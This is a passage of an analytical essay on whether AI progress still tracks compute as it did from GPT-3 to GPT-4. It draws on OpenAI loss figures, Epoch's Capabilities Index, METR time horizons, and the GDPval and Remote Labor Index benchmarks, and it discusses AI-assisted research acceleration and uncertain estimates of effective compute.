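How much of this is a return to scaling is in dispute. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks the obvious explanation is a backlog, in which OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research and spare chips in a few months. OpenAI gives a similar account, crediting mainly long-term research and investment in compute, and automation only partly, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Some of the shape may also be an artefact, because OpenAI changed its tokeniser between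 GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can shift the score, and it admits that the held-out sample is small.

OpenAI published no training compute with the data, and that is the figure most needed to test the jump method. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, says he would love to see the same plot with FLOP on the horizontal axis. In the announcement of its newest flagship, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI credits bets on pretraining and reinforcement learning but doesn't say how large they were. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute each developer has, but a developer's stock of chips can't be used to work out how much compute went into a given model. The comparison therefore lacks training compute for the models of 2026.

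Guessing a model's compute can make things worse. In its list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch AI had to infer the compute of Claude 3 Opus from its benchmark scores. That is reasonable for a database, but it means the model can't be used as evidence of how compute affects benchmark scores.

The loss figures yield a prediction that OpenAI could check. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, log-perplexity fell by 0.08, and Greenblatt put the difference between those models at 1 to 1.5 OOMs of effective compute. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 is nearly twice as large, at 0.15, so at the same rate it would have taken 2 to 3 OOMs. Scaling laws suggest it should have taken somewhat more, since each further reduction in loss takes more compute than the last.

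### The index and the time horizons

Epoch's Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. GPT-4 scored about 126, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Scores rose about 24 points in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, then 17 points in the next 13 months.

METR's time horizons grew too fast to fit on METR's own tests:

| Model | Release or test date | Time horizon |
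|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the last row is a lower bound. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent, and the GPT-5 figure predates it. AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with METR's David Rein, gives 4 hours 50 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on the older version of the tests. METR's newer version gave 5 hours 20 minutes, which shows how much the figure depends on the tasks.

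Time horizons also began to grow faster. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's update, calculates that they used to double every 7 months, or grow about 3.3 times a year. For recent models they doubled every 3.5 months, or grew about tenfold a year.

Around 2024, developers changed more than the size of training runs. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* dates the speed-up to the few months when they adopted heavier reinforcement learning, models that reason before answering, and more compute at run time. These changes came too close together to separate their effects. Epoch found no speed-up on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. That test allows five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on.

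The blogger nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's pace of progress on the Epoch index roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's didn't change until late 2025, when it doubled too. He suggests the two changes may have the same cause, and that each company sped up when it learned to do reinforcement learning at scale. A one-time change in each company's training recipe would fit that pattern even if the gain from an OOM of pretraining stayed the same.

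METR investigated Anthropic's case with unusual access and reached a different view. According to thezvi's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI systems helping with the research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't check these findings properly.

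dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted what METR could publish and suspects two effects at once. One is a jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger model family than its Opus line, and the other is a slope about 1.6 times as steep afterwards. A jump with a larger model is what the GPT comparison would lead one to expect. If the steeper slope comes from AI doing research, however, an efficiency rate measured up to 2023 is too low for 2026, and any conversion of jumps into effective OOMs has to use a newer one.

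### How much paid work can current models do?

The jump method also requires placing models on the task-share scale, where GPT-4 was somewhere between 2 and 15 percent. Two benchmarks from late 2025 were meant to measure paid work directly, but their results differ widely.

GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025, has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy. Experienced professionals based the tasks on their own work, such as writing a legal brief or making an engineering drawing. Other experts in the same occupation compared the AI's work with a professional's without knowing which was which. At launch, they rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional's on just under half of the tasks. Three months later, OpenAI reported about 71 percent for GPT-5.2.

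The Remote Labor Index, from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields including video animation, architecture and game development. The average project took a person almost 29 hours. Human judges decided whether a client would have accepted the AI's work as a finished commission. When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects.

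Neither percentage is a task share. GDPval errs on the high side because it supplies the instructions and files at the start and requires only one product, so it doesn't test finding out what the client wants, which is often the hard part of a job. It also doesn't test whether a firm could hand the work over within a year. The Remote Labor Index errs on the low side. It gives no credit for a project that is mostly right, though a freelancer with AI might finish that project in half the time, and it is weighted towards design and media work that is hard for language models. Both sets of scores also predate the models of 2026, which would probably do better.

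In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that benchmarks overstate what AI models can do. Using newer data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI, he finds that the tasks it completes in real research are much shorter than METR's horizons would suggest. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's systems completed 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's trend. AI research at these companies isn't typical office work, but their staff have good reason to hand over whatever they can to AI.

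We can also estimate AI's share of cognitive work from revenue. The largest developers each have annual sales in the tens of billions of dollars. If the whole industry sold $200 billion, AI's share would be 0.4 percent under Davidson's rule, which counts each percent of cognitive work as $500 billion. But sales understate the value of the work. If buyers paid a twentieth of what the labour would have cost, the same sales would correspond to 8 percent.

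The best current models could do more than 20 percent of cognitive tasks if GDPval is the better guide, or well under 20 percent if the freelance projects or revenue are. The start of the effective FLOP gap is therefore no easier to locate with these models than it was with GPT-4, even though they score far higher.

### Has the old rate held?

The method would clearly succeed if a model pretrained on about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP beat GPT-4 by as much as GPT-4 beat GPT-3, with the new model and GPT-4 given the same post-training. It would fail if the gain were clearly smaller. GPT-4.5 is the closest thing to that experiment. It was about 60 percent of a jump beyond GPT-4 in compute, and its improvement was on trend. Users' disappointment is weak evidence against this, since they were comparing GPT-4.5 with models from the previous few months.

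GPT-5 instead tests whether compute still tracks improvement at all. On METR's newer tests, GPT-4's time horizon was 3.5 minutes and GPT-5's was 214 minutes, a gain of 5.9 doublings, compared with 5.1 from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Epoch says that most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, so the next table assumes that GPT-5 used three times as much as GPT-4. It also assumes that algorithms improved threefold a year and that reasoning techniques added another factor of ten.

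| | GPT-3 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doublings of time horizon | 5.1 | 5.9 |
| Raw compute | 1.8 OOMs | 0.5 OOMs |
| Doublings per OOM of raw compute | 2.8 | about 12 |
| Compute and algorithms | 3.1 OOMs | 1.6 OOMs |
| Doublings per OOM | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Compute, algorithms and reasoning | 3.1 OOMs | 2.6 OOMs |
| Doublings per OOM | 1.6 | 2.3 |

The old rate no longer holds for raw compute. At least on software tasks, an improvement the size of GPT-4's took far less than another hundredfold increase. Adding the other two sources brings the rate to within about 40 percent of the old one, which is close given how rough the inputs are. If GPT-5 used almost ten times GPT-4's compute, the last figure falls from 2.3 to 1.9.

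Public opinion didn't reflect a sixtyfold increase in the length of software task a model could complete. *Notes and updates on GPT-5* says its author expected a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 but concluded that GPT-5 was not a big step up from GPT-4. The count of jumps relies on users' impressions like this one.

The better fit in the bottom row is only weak support for the method, because estimates of effective compute have become hard to prove wrong. Epoch got its factor of ten for reasoning by comparing benchmark scores, so the factor already includes part of the improvement it is meant to explain. With enough freedom in choosing algorithmic efficiency, one could make any model fit the old rate. A real test would require measuring efficiency separately, for example by training models with the old and new recipes side by side.

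Even that is harder than it sounds, because some algorithms help more in larger training runs. The advantage of transformers over LSTMs, for example, grew with scale. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which splitting a model into specialised parts makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. A company that measured the efficiency gain on a small run would underestimate the contribution of its algorithms and overestimate that of the extra compute. Davidson thinks the error is small if companies remeasure every few months at their current scale, as he guesses they do, and he asks them to publish the results. OpenAI could help the jump method most by publishing the training compute of the 13 models whose losses it has already released.
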